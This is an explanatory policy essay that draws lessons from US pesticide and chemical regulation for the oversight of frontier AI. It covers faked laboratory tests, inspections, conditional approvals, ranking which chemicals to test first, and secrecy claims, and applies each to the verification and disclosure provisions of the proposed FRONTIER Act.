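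A product may be safe even if its tests were faked. Chemagro's successor repeated the mouse studies, and EPA toxicologists found the new studies satisfactory in 1982. But IBT had also passed toxaphene, an insecticide that later caused liver cancer in rodents in a government study. The EPA canceled most uses of toxaphene in 1982. Nobody could tell which chemicals were harmful until someone repeated the tests.

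### Inspecting the laboratories

The FDA issued rules on Good Laboratory Practice in 1978. The EPA issued its own for toxicology studies in 1983 and extended them to nearly all pesticide research in 1989. The rules require a written study plan, trained staff, separate rooms for different species, calibrated equipment, and records that let an inspector trace a published number back to the animal it came from. In the report, the company must state that the study followed the rules, list where it differed from them, or state that it does not know whether the study followed them.

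Inspectors then have to visit. GAO's *Improvements Needed in EPA's Good Laboratory Practices Inspection Program* (2014) found that the EPA had carried out 345 pesticide inspections in five years, or 69 a year, while about 1,400 laboratories were eligible. At that rate, an average laboratory could expect a visit every

1,400 ÷ 69 ≈ 20 years.

The FDA aimed for an inspection every two years. The EPA's inspection staff had fallen from eight to four and its inspection budget from $1.4 million to $0.7 million. Most inspections took place after the EPA had decided on the pesticide. In the previous five years the agency had not refused or revoked any registration because of an inspection, although it had made companies repeat studies.

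Some laboratories wanted more inspections because foreign regulators may reject data from a laboratory that no government has inspected. The EPA considered charging fees for inspections, as many other countries do. The EPA can also use other countries' inspections. In May 2024, it stopped accepting studies from Palamur Biosciences, an Indian laboratory, after an Indian inspection suggested the laboratory might have falsified data (EPA, 2024).

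An AI regulator could borrow most of these rules. Before an evaluation, the tester would write down the questions, the scoring method and the exact version of the model. The tester would also keep every transcript, including those from abandoned runs, so that a developer could not run a test ten times and report only the best result.

Checking would be far easier than it was for Gross. Repeating a cancer study takes two years and hundreds of animals, while repeating many AI evaluations takes hours or days. A regulator with access to the model could rerun a random tenth of the reported tests before release. That would catch invented numbers and hidden runs, but not a test that measured the wrong thing, because the second run would have the same flaw.

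### Who hires the evaluator

Under Good Laboratory Practice, the pesticide company still chooses and pays the laboratory, and a laboratory known for reporting unfavorable results may find it harder to attract customers. One Justice Department investigator told Schneider that companies had gone to IBT because it was "the place to get the results they wanted".

AI developers run many of their safety tests themselves, like a pesticide company with its own laboratory. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, said in 2025 that it took no payment from AI companies for this work, though it accepted free access and computing credits. Refusing fees removes one source of pressure on an outside tester, but the developer still decides whether the tester gets access to the model and for how long.

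In April 2025 METR had three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before release and called its findings preliminary. The *Financial Times* reported that month that OpenAI was giving some testers days, when they had once had months. That August METR got more information about GPT-5, including the model's written reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR disclosed this requirement and said it had not applied to its other published reports. This does not show that OpenAI changed a finding, but readers cannot tell whether a company changed a report it had to approve. That is a good reason for a law to forbid such approval except to protect specific secrets.

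METR has suggested that outsiders could check developers' internal results as well as running separate tests. Such checks would resemble inspections under Good Laboratory Practice. The checks would make good use of scarce experts if those experts could see the raw transcripts and choose which tests to examine.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require the very largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. The verifiers could see unredacted records at any time and would break the law if they misrepresented their findings, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The bill would do less about payment, because developers would still choose and pay their verifiers. GAO would report to Congress every year on whether verifiers were really independent of the industry.

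This problem would be worse in frontier AI, where perhaps five or ten companies would be large enough to need a verifier. IBT had scores of clients and could have lost one without closing. A verifier with only two clients would know, as would the clients, that losing one would halve its income.

Supporters of the bill hope for a lot from competition among verifiers. In *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, calls for a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". Competition should lower prices and may improve methods, but toxicology labs competed too, and results were still faked. Holding verifiers accountable for outcomes works when harms are common. For a catastrophe that might happen once in fifty years, a careless verifier could collect fees for decades and probably look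 as good as a careful one. AVERI, a research institute for AI verification, also praised the bill but asked Congress to clarify its auditing provisions.

A better arrangement would have developers pay into a fund and the government assign each developer a verifier from the licensed list, perhaps a new one every few years. Verifiers would then have little reason to please developers, though they might want to please the officials who assign the work. An administration that disliked a developer could also send it a hostile verifier, so the government should choose at random among the verifiers qualified for the job. Congress should also bar verifiers' senior staff from joining a developer they have recently checked, since Wright's move between Monsanto and IBT suggests how much harm such job changes can do.

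### Sale first, missing data later

The EPA can grant a pesticide a *conditional registration* when some data are missing. It can do this for products very similar to registered ones, for new uses of a registered product, and for new active ingredients when the company has not had enough time to meet a recently introduced data requirement. For a new ingredient, the EPA must also find that its use is in the public interest and will not cause unreasonable harm in the meantime. Companies usually get one to four years to supply the missing data.

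In 2010 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, complained that conditional registration, meant to be an exception, had become the usual practice. The EPA's database listed 11,205 of 16,156 registrations (69%) as conditional, but the EPA said this figure was much too high. It explained that its software could not change a registration from conditional to unconditional once the data arrived, and that staff had also used the word "conditional" for other things, such as a request to change a label. GAO accepted that the count was wrong but could not work out the right one.

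It also could not find out how often the missing data had arrived. Twenty product managers were each responsible for about 800 registrations, and they kept track with spreadsheets, handwritten notes and memory. GAO had told the EPA about a similar problem in 1986, and the agency replied then that it was developing an automated system.

The EPA conditionally registered foramsulfuron, a weedkiller, in November 2002, with two studies of its effects on plants due in December 2004. When the agency reviewed the chemical in 2012, it discovered that it had never received them. The company did send a study on honeybees for acetamiprid, an insecticide, but the agency still had not read it about ten years later.

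EPA officials defended the system by saying that they had judged each product safe enough before registering it. They could not remember ever canceling a registration because of the later data. The missing studies may have been mostly unimportant, or nobody may have read them. NRDC's *Yes, EPA Pesticide Loophole is a Mess* argues that the EPA improperly let two other products onto the market this way, including nanosilver, which kills microbes. In 2017 a federal appeals court threw out one nanosilver registration because the agency had not shown that the registration was in the public interest.

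After the audit, the EPA trained its staff, introduced new codes for recording each registration's status and rewrote its website, according to EPA's *Conditional Registration* (2014). These changes made the records more accurate, but a company that is already selling its product still has little reason to hurry.

Some conditional releases of AI models would be sensible. If a new test for hacking ability appears a week before launch, delaying the launch for it might do more harm than good. But a model may be obsolete in six months, so a deadline of one to four years would often be too late for the results to matter. Permission should instead expire after perhaps 30 days unless the regulator has received and accepted the results. This would give the developer a reason to keep track of the deadline. The regulator would need enough staff to review the results on time, or customers would lose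 access to safe models. An open-weight release should never be conditional, because nobody can recall it.

### Review every fifteen years

The EPA must review each pesticide registration at least every 15 years. Older pesticides had entered the market under tests that later became obsolete, and in 1988 Congress sped up the first round of re-examination (Ferguson and Gray, 1989, *1988 FIFRA Amendments*). The present program began in 2007. If the agency needs more information, it can issue a *data call-in* and suspend the registration of a company that does not comply.

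The first full cycle was due by October 2022, but Congress later moved the deadline to 2026. In May 2026 the EPA's inspector general reported that 799 cases were due for review by the end of the fiscal year, 30 September, and that the agency had "lagged" in completing them, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA's FY 2026 Top Management Challenges Include Meeting Statutory Requirements* (2026). That figure is the total due, so not all 799 were late. Companies can keep selling a pesticide when its review is late, so delay by the agency helps them, whereas delay in reviewing a new product keeps it off the market.

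The EPA can also act between reviews if it learns of a danger. Cancellation is slow, because the company can demand a hearing and usually keep selling the pesticide until the hearing is over. The EPA began canceling some uses of carbofuran, an insecticide, after it judged the risks to consumers, farm workers and wildlife unacceptable. If a danger is more urgent, the EPA can suspend sales during the cancellation process, and in an emergency it can do so before any hearing.

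The agency used the emergency power in 1986 against dinoseb, a weedkiller, because of evidence that exposure could cause birth defects in the children of pregnant farm workers and make men sterile. It estimated that 45,000 workers came into contact with dinoseb. Tests from IBT, the laboratory Gross had visited ten years earlier, had helped dinoseb stay on the market.

Fifteen years is far too long to wait before reviewing an AI model again, but the reason for reviewing pesticides again applies even more strongly to AI. Testers keep finding better ways to bring out what a model can do, so a model that passed last year's tests might fail this year's. A developer should have to repeat the main tests every year for any model still on sale, and sooner if the regulator adopts a much better test. To avoid a backlog like the EPA's, permission to sell the model should lapse if the developer does not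 file on time. If the regulator is late, the model should stay on sale unless the new results look worse, because it already has a record of use, unlike a new model, and many customers may depend on it.

### A useful model and a rare catastrophe

The test a verifier would apply under FRONTIER resembles FIFRA's in weighing benefits against risks. TSCA, by contrast, has excluded costs from the risk finding since 2016. FRONTIER's verifier would assess whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation, which Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Failing the test would not by itself block a release.

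Suppose 100 million people use a model and each gains $200 a year from it, a total benefit of $20 billion. Suppose also that the model might help someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so the epidemic would cost about $10 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk if the yearly chance of an epidemic is below

$20 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 1 in 500.

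If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $1 billion a year and the model passes easily. If it is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails badly. Nobody can currently tell these cases apart with much confidence. Under FRONTIER, a verifier hired by the developer would have to choose between them. The developer would have excellent evidence about its number of users and hardly any about the epidemic. Such a balance will probably favor release, since reviewers tend to give more weight to what they can count.

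The calculation should also count only the benefit and risk that this model adds. If a rival already provides most of the same benefit, the extra benefit from this model might be $1 billion, and the break-even chance would fall to 1 in 10,000. The extra risk would also be smaller if the rival could already help start the same epidemic.

Under a rule like TSCA's, the regulator would decide whether the risk was unreasonable without considering the $20 billion. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths is an average of 100 deaths a year, and many people would call that unreasonable for a consumer product. The regulator would then restrict the model until the risk was acceptable, perhaps by making the developer block certain biology questions and check who its customers were. If no restriction was enough, the model would stay off the market, however useful it was to vaccine developers and others.

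A rule like the EU's would go further and bar any model that could give serious help with a biological weapon, unless almost nobody could access that ability. The developer would get no credit for safeguards that users could remove. Such a rule is too strict for a model on the developer's own servers, where good safeguards and vetted access might make the exposure negligible. It suits open-weight models much better, because anyone with the weights can train away the model's refusals.

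The best model for an AI law may be American pesticide law's use of two standards. The EPA weighs a pesticide's benefits against harm to wildlife, but hardly considers them when it judges residues in food, which few people can avoid. An AI regulator could likewise weigh a model's benefits against bad advice, lost jobs or ordinary fraud, but judge catastrophic risk against a fixed limit, because people who never use a model would still be exposed to an epidemic it helped to start. Congress would have to choose the limit, and a strict one would sometimes keep a very useful model off the market to prevent a disaster that would not have happened anyway.

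## Choosing which existing chemicals to test first

Most industrial chemicals on the American market have never been reviewed, while pesticides are reviewed again every 15 years. More than 62,000 industrial chemicals were already in commerce when TSCA took effect, and Congress let companies keep selling them without any finding that they were safe. According to Bergeson and Engler's *TSCA Chemical Safety* (2026), many people mistook this exemption for approval, and companies built factories and supply chains around chemicals that no official had examined.

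Congress had hoped for more testing than the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) produced. Markell's *An Overview of TSCA, its History and Key Underlying Assumptions* quotes Senator James Pearson telling the Senate in 1976 that "[c]hemicals, not people, must be put to the test." But the law set no schedule for testing existing chemicals, and in more than 30 years the EPA issued only 130 rules requiring tests.

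An AI law would probably start with a similar exemption, because many capable models are already in use and nobody is likely to withdraw them all for testing.

### What the 1984 survey found

In 1980 the federal National Toxicology Program asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to find out how much anyone knew about the chemicals in use. The resulting report, *Toxicity Testing* (1984), took three years and thousands of hours of work, much of it by volunteers.

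Its committees combined the lists of industrial chemicals, pesticides, drugs, food additives and cosmetic ingredients. The combined list had 65,725 entries, or about 53,500 substances after allowing for duplicates. The committees drew a random sample of 675 substances and set aside those without a minimum of toxicity data. They then picked 100 of the rest at random, spread across the categories, for close study.

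According to the National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions*, about 18% of drug ingredients had enough good tests for a complete assessment of their dangers to health. The figure was 10% for pesticides, 5% for food additives, 2% for cosmetic ingredients and zero for the 40 industrial chemicals examined.

With a sample of 40, a few percent of industrial chemicals could still have had complete data. The committees also could not see companies' unpublished results, though they thought this mattered most for drugs. But they had picked the 100 from substances with at least some data, so data on the others were presumably worse. Many of the existing tests were poor, and between half and two-thirds of the long-term studies needed repeating. The committees found no data on human exposure levels for 36 of the 100 substances.

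The data gap persisted into the late 1990s, even for the chemicals that companies produced in the largest volumes. In *Toxic Ignorance* (1997), the Environmental Defense Fund could not find basic test results in the public record for nearly 75% of them. A year later, the EPA found no toxicity data for 43% of high-volume chemicals and a full basic set for only 7%, according to Applegate and Baer's *Strategies for Closing the Chemical Data Gap*.

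### Cheap tests and what they miss

In the early 1980s, a standard cancer study in rats and mice cost about $500,000 and could take five years. Testing all 62,000 industrial chemicals this way would have cost $31 billion and covered only cancer. The most widely used cheap test, which checks whether a chemical causes mutations in *Salmonella* bacteria, cost about $1,200, or $74 million for all of them.

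The National Academies' *Detailed Description of the Operation of an Illustrative System* set out a way to combine the two. A computer would first sort about 70,000 chemicals by use, production volume, structure and any toxicity already on record. Assessors would then read short files on the ones that looked worrying. If a chemical still looked worrying, an expert committee would read a longer file on it, at a cost of about $2,000, before anyone paid for a laboratory test.

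The *Salmonella* test correctly classified 60% to 80% of chemicals. The committee guessed that about 5% of chemicals were carcinogens of at least medium strength, but called that guess highly speculative. At that rate, 50 of every 1,000 chemicals would be dangerous. If the test were right 70% of the time for both carcinogens and harmless chemicals, it would flag 35 of the 50 dangerous chemicals and miss 15. It would also flag 285 harmless ones.

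Running the long study only on the 320 flagged chemicals would save about two-thirds of the money and could still find 70% of the carcinogens. But the 15 missed carcinogens would look safer than they did before testing, including asbestos, which the *Salmonella* test does not detect. Combining several cheap tests gave the right answer for 82% to 90% of chemicals, though only in a small set whose effects scientists already knew.

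### Morone and Woodhouse's strategy

Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, asked why risky civilian technologies had not yet caused a catastrophe in the United States. They acknowledged that it might have been luck, but they also found regulators using parts of a sensible strategy. Regulators tried to guard against the worst outcomes and err on the side of caution. They tested in advance where they could, and since they could not test everything, they ranked the risks and started with the worst. They often learned from their mistakes.

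The Interagency Testing Committee, which TSCA had created, ranked existing industrial chemicals for testing. Its staff searched scientific articles on toxicity by computer, then scored the chemicals they found on production volume, likely releases, the number of people exposed and similarity to known poisons. The highest-scoring chemicals got a closer review, and the committee read files of 10 to 50 pages on about 60 chemicals a year. It spent about $400,000 a year on this work. By 1986 it had considered nearly 4,000 chemicals, reviewed about 500 in detail and recommended more than 100 chemicals or groups for testing.

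Morone and Woodhouse called this effort to set priorities a genuine breakthrough but thought its success so far was limited. The scores depended on exposure, and the exposure data were very bad. The main source was a 1972 survey of 5,000 workplaces. Many degreasing solvents contained chlorobenzene, so the survey counted every employee at a workplace that used such solvents as exposed to it. The EPA later concluded that such assumptions had exaggerated exposure by up to 1,000%.

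The committee also tried to save time by recommending whole groups of chemicals, such as dyes based on benzidine. But there were about 500 of these dyes, sold under 25,000 trade names, and they were too different from one another to test as a group. The EPA was slow to act on the recommendations. By mid-1980 it had proposed responses to only four of the 33 chemicals whose one-year deadline had passed, and it caught up only after the Natural Resources Defense Council sued.

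Learning from mistakes had worked better than Morone and Woodhouse expected, at least with pesticides. Beekeepers noticed their bees dying soon after farmers began spraying orchards in the 1870s. Entomologists put a net over a tree with bees inside and sprayed it, and most of the bees died. By the 1890s, farm advisers were telling growers not to spray until the blossom was over. But beekeepers find dead bees within days, while a cancer may appear 20 or 30 years after exposure. Pesticides also involved only about 600 chemicals to watch, compared with 60,000 chemicals in all.

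Morone and Woodhouse's claim that the country had avoided catastrophe depends partly on what counts as one. They defined a severe threat as one that might kill thousands of people a year. They also cited estimates that chemicals at work and in consumer products, together with air and water pollution, caused 4% to 10% of cancer deaths. About 460,000 Americans died of cancer in 1985, so that would be 18,000 to 46,000 deaths a year. They pointed out that many of these deaths came from asbestos, mining, welding and similar hazards rather than from new synthetic chemicals. But asbestos, which caused some of the worst harm, was already well known to be dangerous.

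### High priority, low priority and neither

The 2016 amendments made the EPA review old chemicals as well as new ones. The agency first classifies each chemical as high or low priority, using the tests in its *Prioritization of Existing Chemicals Under TSCA*. A chemical is high priority if it "may present an unreasonable risk" because of a possible hazard and a possible route of exposure. It is low priority only if the EPA has enough information to establish that it does not meet that description. Officials consider factors such as how long the chemical lasts in the environment, whether it builds up in living things, and whether companies store it near drinking water, but they must ignore costs.

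The standard for low priority is good because a company cannot earn the label by knowing nothing about its product. But an unstudied chemical does not become high priority either unless the EPA picks it. It has no label, and companies can keep selling it.

So far the EPA has drawn its candidates from a list of chemicals whose hazards and uses already concerned it, last updated in 2014. The first 20 high-priority chemicals, named in December 2019, included seven chlorinated solvents, six phthalates (mostly used to soften plastics) and four flame retardants, according to Van Ness Feldman's *EPA Publishes Final List of 'Next' 20 High-Priority Chemicals* (2020). The agency named 20 low-priority chemicals two months later. The EPA's *Prioritization Actions Under TSCA* lists five more high-priority chemicals designated in December 2024, including vinyl chloride, a well-known carcinogen. Starting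 with known dangers makes sense if the aim is to prevent harm soon, but it does little about the thousands of chemicals without data.

The EPA has nine to 12 months to decide a chemical's priority. If the priority is high, the agency has three years to evaluate the chemical's risk, according to AIHA (2020), an association of workplace-health specialists. If the EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must propose a rule within one year and finalize it within two. Each time it completes an evaluation that no manufacturer requested, it must add at least one high-priority chemical to the queue.

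The agency has not come close to meeting this schedule. Going by the list in Beveridge & Diamond's *What to Expect Under TSCA in 2026*, it had evaluated 21 chemicals by January 2026, including ten it started right after the amendments. Only nine were from the 20 it had named in 2019, and it finished the first of those in September 2024, nearly five years after naming it. A court-supervised agreement required it to finish the other 11 by the end of 2026. At 21 chemicals in nine and a half years, evaluating 1% of the original 62,000 would take about 280 years.

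Part of the delay comes from changes of administration. The EPA wrote its procedures for these evaluations in 2017, replaced them in 2024 and proposed in 2025 to return to most of the 2017 approach, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026). The main dispute was whether to judge a chemical as a whole or one use at a time. After 2021, the agency also revisited the first ten evaluations because its policy had changed.

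By early 2026 the 21 evaluations had led to five final rules, and all five were being challenged in court. The EPA was reconsidering three of them. On 15 September the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out a fourth, on the solvent methylene chloride (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). The fifth was on asbestos.

### Asbestos

Doctors knew asbestos was extremely dangerous long before 1976, so nobody needed a priority score to identify it. In 1989 the EPA banned nearly all products containing it, but two years later the Fifth Circuit set most of the ban aside. At the time, TSCA required the agency to choose the least burdensome rule that would deal with the risk, and the court held that the EPA had not properly considered anything milder than a ban. The EPA also had to study the toxicity of asbestos substitutes.

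The court had a point about replacements, because a ban does harm if manufacturers switch to something worse. But with so little data on most chemicals, the EPA would have had to investigate several others before each ban. After it failed to ban asbestos, it seemed unlikely to succeed with other chemicals, and Bergeson and Engler say the ruling effectively ended its attempts to ban existing ones.

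Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and in March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that companies still imported. Most uses had to end within two years, but some have longer. The Department of Energy is allowed to use asbestos gaskets at a nuclear site in South Carolina until 2037.

Industry groups argued that the ban went too far because the EPA could have relied on the exposure limits it had set to protect workers during the phase-out. Unions and health groups argued that the rule did not go far enough. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Engelhardt, 2026), holding that none of the challengers had standing, meaning a sufficient legal stake in the case. The court therefore did not decide whether the ban was justified.

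Gelman (2026) notes in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that this is the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive an appeal, and that the appeal was heard by the same court that struck down the 1989 ban. The rule does not cover asbestos already in older buildings. The EPA finished evaluating that asbestos in December 2024 but had not scheduled a rule for it as of January 2026.

The EPA had picked the right chemical and had good evidence against it, but could not act on that evidence. How the agency ranked chemicals and any missing tests had little to do with the 35-year gap between the two bans.

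### What a test is worth

A test is worth paying for if its result might change what somebody does. A simple estimate of its value is

chance of harm × harm avoided × chance the test detects it − cost of the test.

The numbers below are invented. "Harm avoided" means the harm the regulator would prevent by restricting the chemical after a bad test result.

| Chemical | Chance it is harmful | Harm avoided | Chance of detection | Cost | Value of test |
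|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known carcinogen | 99% | $0 | 95% | $1 million | −$1 million |
| Dye | 40% | $10 million | 90% | $1 million | $2.6 million |
| Solvent | 10% | $100 million | 80% | $1 million | $7 million |
| Plastic additive | 2% | $2 billion | 50% | $2 million | $18 million |

A regulator who ranked these chemicals by how likely they were to be harmful would start at the top of the table. Ranking them by the value of the test reverses the order. The additive is probably safe and the test for it is poor, but so many people would be exposed to it that testing it is the best use of the money. (With a fixed budget, it is better to divide by the cost than to subtract it, which gives the same order here.)

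Testing a known carcinogen is a waste, because the regulator already has enough evidence to restrict it. Testing is also a waste if the regulator could not restrict the chemical whatever the result. After 1991 the EPA was nearly unable to ban chemicals, although a bad result could still persuade companies or states to act.

The ranking is only as reliable as the guesses used to produce it. If the additive has a 0.2% chance of being harmful instead of 2%, the value of the test falls to zero, and nobody can reliably tell those two chances apart for a chemical without data. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which can take a useful product off the market.

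### Which AI tests should come first

Frontier AI has so few makers that a regulator could examine every leading model, as the EPA never could with old chemicals. It would run short of time on the versions of those models, their uses and the kinds of harm. Take 40 new models a year with five updates each, as before, or 240 versions. Suppose the regulator worried about ten kinds of harm, such as help with pathogens or with hacking. Suppose also that customers could use each version in four ways: as a chatbot, with access to other software, as a team of agents, or after training it further themselves. That makes

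240 × 10 × 4 = 9,600 possible tests.

If each test took one person a week, a staff of 50 could do about 2,400 a year, a quarter of the total.

The regulator could shorten the list by first testing each model in its most dangerous form, with its refusals trained away, the best available tools and plenty of computing time. If a model in that form can't help anyone make a pathogen, its weaker forms almost certainly can't either. This would need only one test per model for each kind of harm, or 400 in all, and the regulator could then examine the models that proved dangerous more closely. The versions of a single model have much more in common than the benzidine dyes, which were too different from one another for testing by group to work.

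An update can add new abilities, so each one would need a quick screen. Automated question sets in biology and computer security would be enough, along with short hacking exercises that software can score. These take hours of computer time and little staff time. An update that scores about the same as a version that has passed the full tests can wait, while one that scores much higher should be tested sooner. Training compute is also easy to check, but it is of little use for screening updates.

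These screens can fail in the same way as the *Salmonella* test. A question set measures a model's knowledge, so it could miss an update that adds no knowledge but makes the model much better at carrying out a long plan. The regulator should therefore use several screens that measure different things.

The value of a test also depends on when the result arrives. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, a bad result a month after release can still prevent most of the harm. For an open-weight model, a result at that point comes too late, so models whose weights are about to be published should be tested first. Open-weight models already in circulation should usually be among the last tested, because a regulator could do little with a bad result except warn hospitals and software companies what to prepare for. A regulator should also not spend weeks confirming a dangerous ability that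 the developer has already reported, because the report is enough evidence to require safeguards.

The regulator should spend most of its time on harms that experience would reveal too late. If a model makes ordinary fraud easier, banks will notice fairly soon, much as the beekeepers did, and the developer can respond. But it would be unacceptable to wait for the first epidemic to learn that a model can help cause one. With these priorities, some fraud will happen that a test before release could have prevented.

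Any ranking will put some dangerous items near the bottom. A regulator could use a tenth of its tests, 240 a year, on items picked at random from those it would otherwise skip. These tests would show roughly how often the ranking was wrong, but would probably miss rare dangers. If seven of the 7,440 low-ranked items were dangerous, 240 random tests would have only about a one in five chance of including any. The regulator should therefore move an item up the ranking as soon as users or developers report an incident. It should also publish a list of what it has not tested, so that nobody assumes a low-ranked item has passed.

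## Secrecy claims: making companies justify what they withhold

A regulator that publishes test results will soon get requests from companies to keep them secret. Section 14 of TSCA governs such requests for industrial chemicals. A company can claim that information it files is *confidential business information*, and if the claim is valid, the EPA generally may not publish it.

In 2005 GAO reported that about 95% of premanufacture notices contained at least one secrecy claim. The company usually just marked the information as confidential, and the claim then lasted indefinitely. EPA staff had to investigate each claim individually to overturn it, and they challenged about 14 a year. Companies withdrew nearly all of the challenged claims. The EPA had presumably picked weak ones, but its own 1992 study also found that unjustified claims were common.

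Companies had good reason to claim secrecy, because a claim cost almost nothing and publication might help a competitor. But the secrecy harmed other people. State officials, for example, wanted the information to plan for chemical emergencies, and the EPA could not share it with them.

### What a company must now explain

Since 2016 a company has had to give reasons for most secrecy claims when it files them, which is called *substantiation*. It still doesn't have to give reasons for some routine secrets, such as customers' names, exact production volumes and details of how it makes the chemical. Most other claims lapse after ten years unless the company renews them. In health and safety studies, the company can withhold only the parts that would reveal its manufacturing process or the proportions of a mixture.

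The questions are in EPA's *Confidential Business Information Claims Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2023), the rule that sets the filing procedure. In short, the company must answer these:

- What harm would publication do to its competitive position, and why is that harm substantial and likely rather than merely possible?
- What has it done to keep the information secret, and has it ever filed the same information openly?
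- Does another federal law require publication, or does the information already appear in a patent, an advertisement or a safety data sheet?
- Is the information a trade secret, and if so, why?
- Could the claim end in less than ten years?
- Has an agency or court already ruled on secrecy for this chemical?

The company must also say, if it wants to hide a chemical's identity, whether people know that the chemical is on sale, whether it leaves the factory as a product or as waste, and whether a competitor could identify it by analyzing a sample. The EPA left the last question out of a rule on older chemicals. The Environmental Defense Fund sued, and in 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had not justified the omission.

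Suppose a company invents an additive for engine oil. Its premanufacture notice gives the EPA the exact structure, while the public sees only a generic name such as "substituted amine". The company does not have to justify withholding the structure yet, because the additive is not on sale. Once production starts, the company must notify the EPA within 30 days and answer the questions used to justify a secrecy claim.

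The company can easily answer most of the questions. It spent four years on the additive, its chemists signed confidentiality agreements, and it has no patent. The difficult question is whether anyone could identify the additive by buying a can of the oil and sending it to a laboratory. The company replies that the additive makes up half a percent of a blend of 20 ingredients, and that separating it would be expensive and might fail.

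If the EPA accepts the secrecy claim, the name stays secret for ten years. The agency gives the additive a code number, so outsiders can tell which public documents concern the same chemical without learning what it is. If an EPA reviewer finds the name on a safety data sheet that the company's German branch has posted online, the agency denies the claim. According to the EPA, it must explain a denial in writing, and the company can appeal to a federal district court. If the company does not appeal within 30 days, the name goes into the next edition of the public inventory.

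### What the EPA has decided

The EPA has 90 days to review a claim. It must review every claim to hide the identity of a chemical that is already on sale, and at least a quarter of the other claims that need reasons, according to EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*. By 1 April 2025 it had made 10,693 decisions:

| Decision | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in full | 6,483 | 61% |
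| Approved in part | 1,168 | 11% |
| Denied in full | 3,042 | 28% |

The agency was much more lenient at first. Of its first 572 decisions, 523 approved the company's claims in full and no more than 15 denied them in full, according to figures in The National Law Review's *EPA Publishes TSCA CBI Review Statistics*. The agency also explained very little. The Environmental Defense Fund counted 608 approvals that gave the same one-sentence reason, essentially that the claim met the law's requirements. EDF complained that, except for claims about a chemical's identity, readers could not tell what kind of information the company was hiding.

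Part of the rise in denials may come from a change in counting. In August 2021 the EPA began to count each chemical in a joint submission separately, so one badly argued submission on 50 chemicals can now produce 50 denials. The totals also combine claims that lacked merit with claims that had incomplete paperwork. Even so, more than a quarter of cases failed completely, although the companies knew they would have to give reasons. This suggests that the old system protected a lot of information that did not deserve protection.

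The EPA is also far behind on its reviews. Its table lists 25,027 cases subject to review and 17,364 still under review, but these figures are inconsistent, because subtracting the finished cases from the total leaves only 7,520. Even the lower figure is about ten times what it would be if the EPA met its 90-day deadline. An average of about 2,850 cases arrived each year, so around 700 would be open at a time. Some of the open cases concern older chemicals with a later deadline, but probably not enough to explain the difference. The information stays secret while a claim is under review, so delay helps the company that made the claim.

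### Regulators, experts and the public

A secret can be safe with one audience and harmful in front of another. Chemical and pesticide laws therefore let some people see more than others:

| Law | Regulator | States and outside experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSCA | Everything the company files | States that ask in writing; doctors and emergency workers who need it | Health and safety studies, generic names, rough production volumes |
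| FIFRA | Everything the company files | Doctors and other qualified people who need it for their work | Safety studies of registered pesticides, on request |
| REACH | The whole registration | National authorities | Toxicity results, free online; study summaries unless ECHA accepts a reason for secrecy |

Under TSCA, outsiders who see secret information normally have to sign a confidentiality agreement. In an emergency, a poison center can get a chemical's name immediately and sign afterwards. Under REACH, a company pays up to several thousand euros for each request to withhold a study summary or similar detail, which discourages companies from claiming secrecy for everything.

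Pesticide companies can tolerate publication partly because FIFRA limits what a rival can do with the studies. For ten years after the EPA registers a new active ingredient, a competitor needs the first company's permission to use its tests to support another registration, and for some years after that the competitor must pay to use them. Anyone who requests the studies must also affirm that they do not represent a foreign or multinational pesticide producer. AI developers have no similar protection, so a rival that reads about a better training method can start using it within days.

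In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe companies compensation if the EPA disclosed trade secrets in pesticide data they had filed between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality. Companies that filed later knew that the EPA might publish their data, so the government owed them nothing. Congress should therefore settle the disclosure rules for AI before developers file anything. If an agency collects test results under a promise of secrecy, as it might in a voluntary review, the government might have to compensate developers for publishing them later.

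### What AI laws require

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would let a developer cut material from its published reports to protect trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer would have to describe each redaction, publish a justification, keep the withheld material for five years and send an unredacted copy to the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. That is more than TSCA required for most secrecy claims before 2016.

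But the bill contains no list of questions for companies to answer. The Under Secretary "may" set standards for justifications but doesn't have to. Without such standards, "this passage contains trade secrets" might be enough to justify a redaction. The sections on reports and verifiers also set no expiry date for redactions and do not require anyone to check a sample of them.

The bill does allow challenges to redactions, but only to those in the verifiers' reports on the very largest developers. The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in, can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that looks too broad, and the Under Secretary must decide within 30 days. Researchers and journalists cannot request a review, and they cannot use the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) because the bill exempts the verifiers' reports from it. Under TSCA, by contrast, the EPA must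 review a secrecy claim when someone requests the information under FOIA.

Developers could impose "reasonable" security rules on the verifiers who see their unredacted records. The yearly auditors would have full access too, but a developer could forbid them to copy documents or take notes. The bill is unclear about whether officials would get the full audit report. One subsection gives them the redacted version, while another seems to require the developer to send them the full one.

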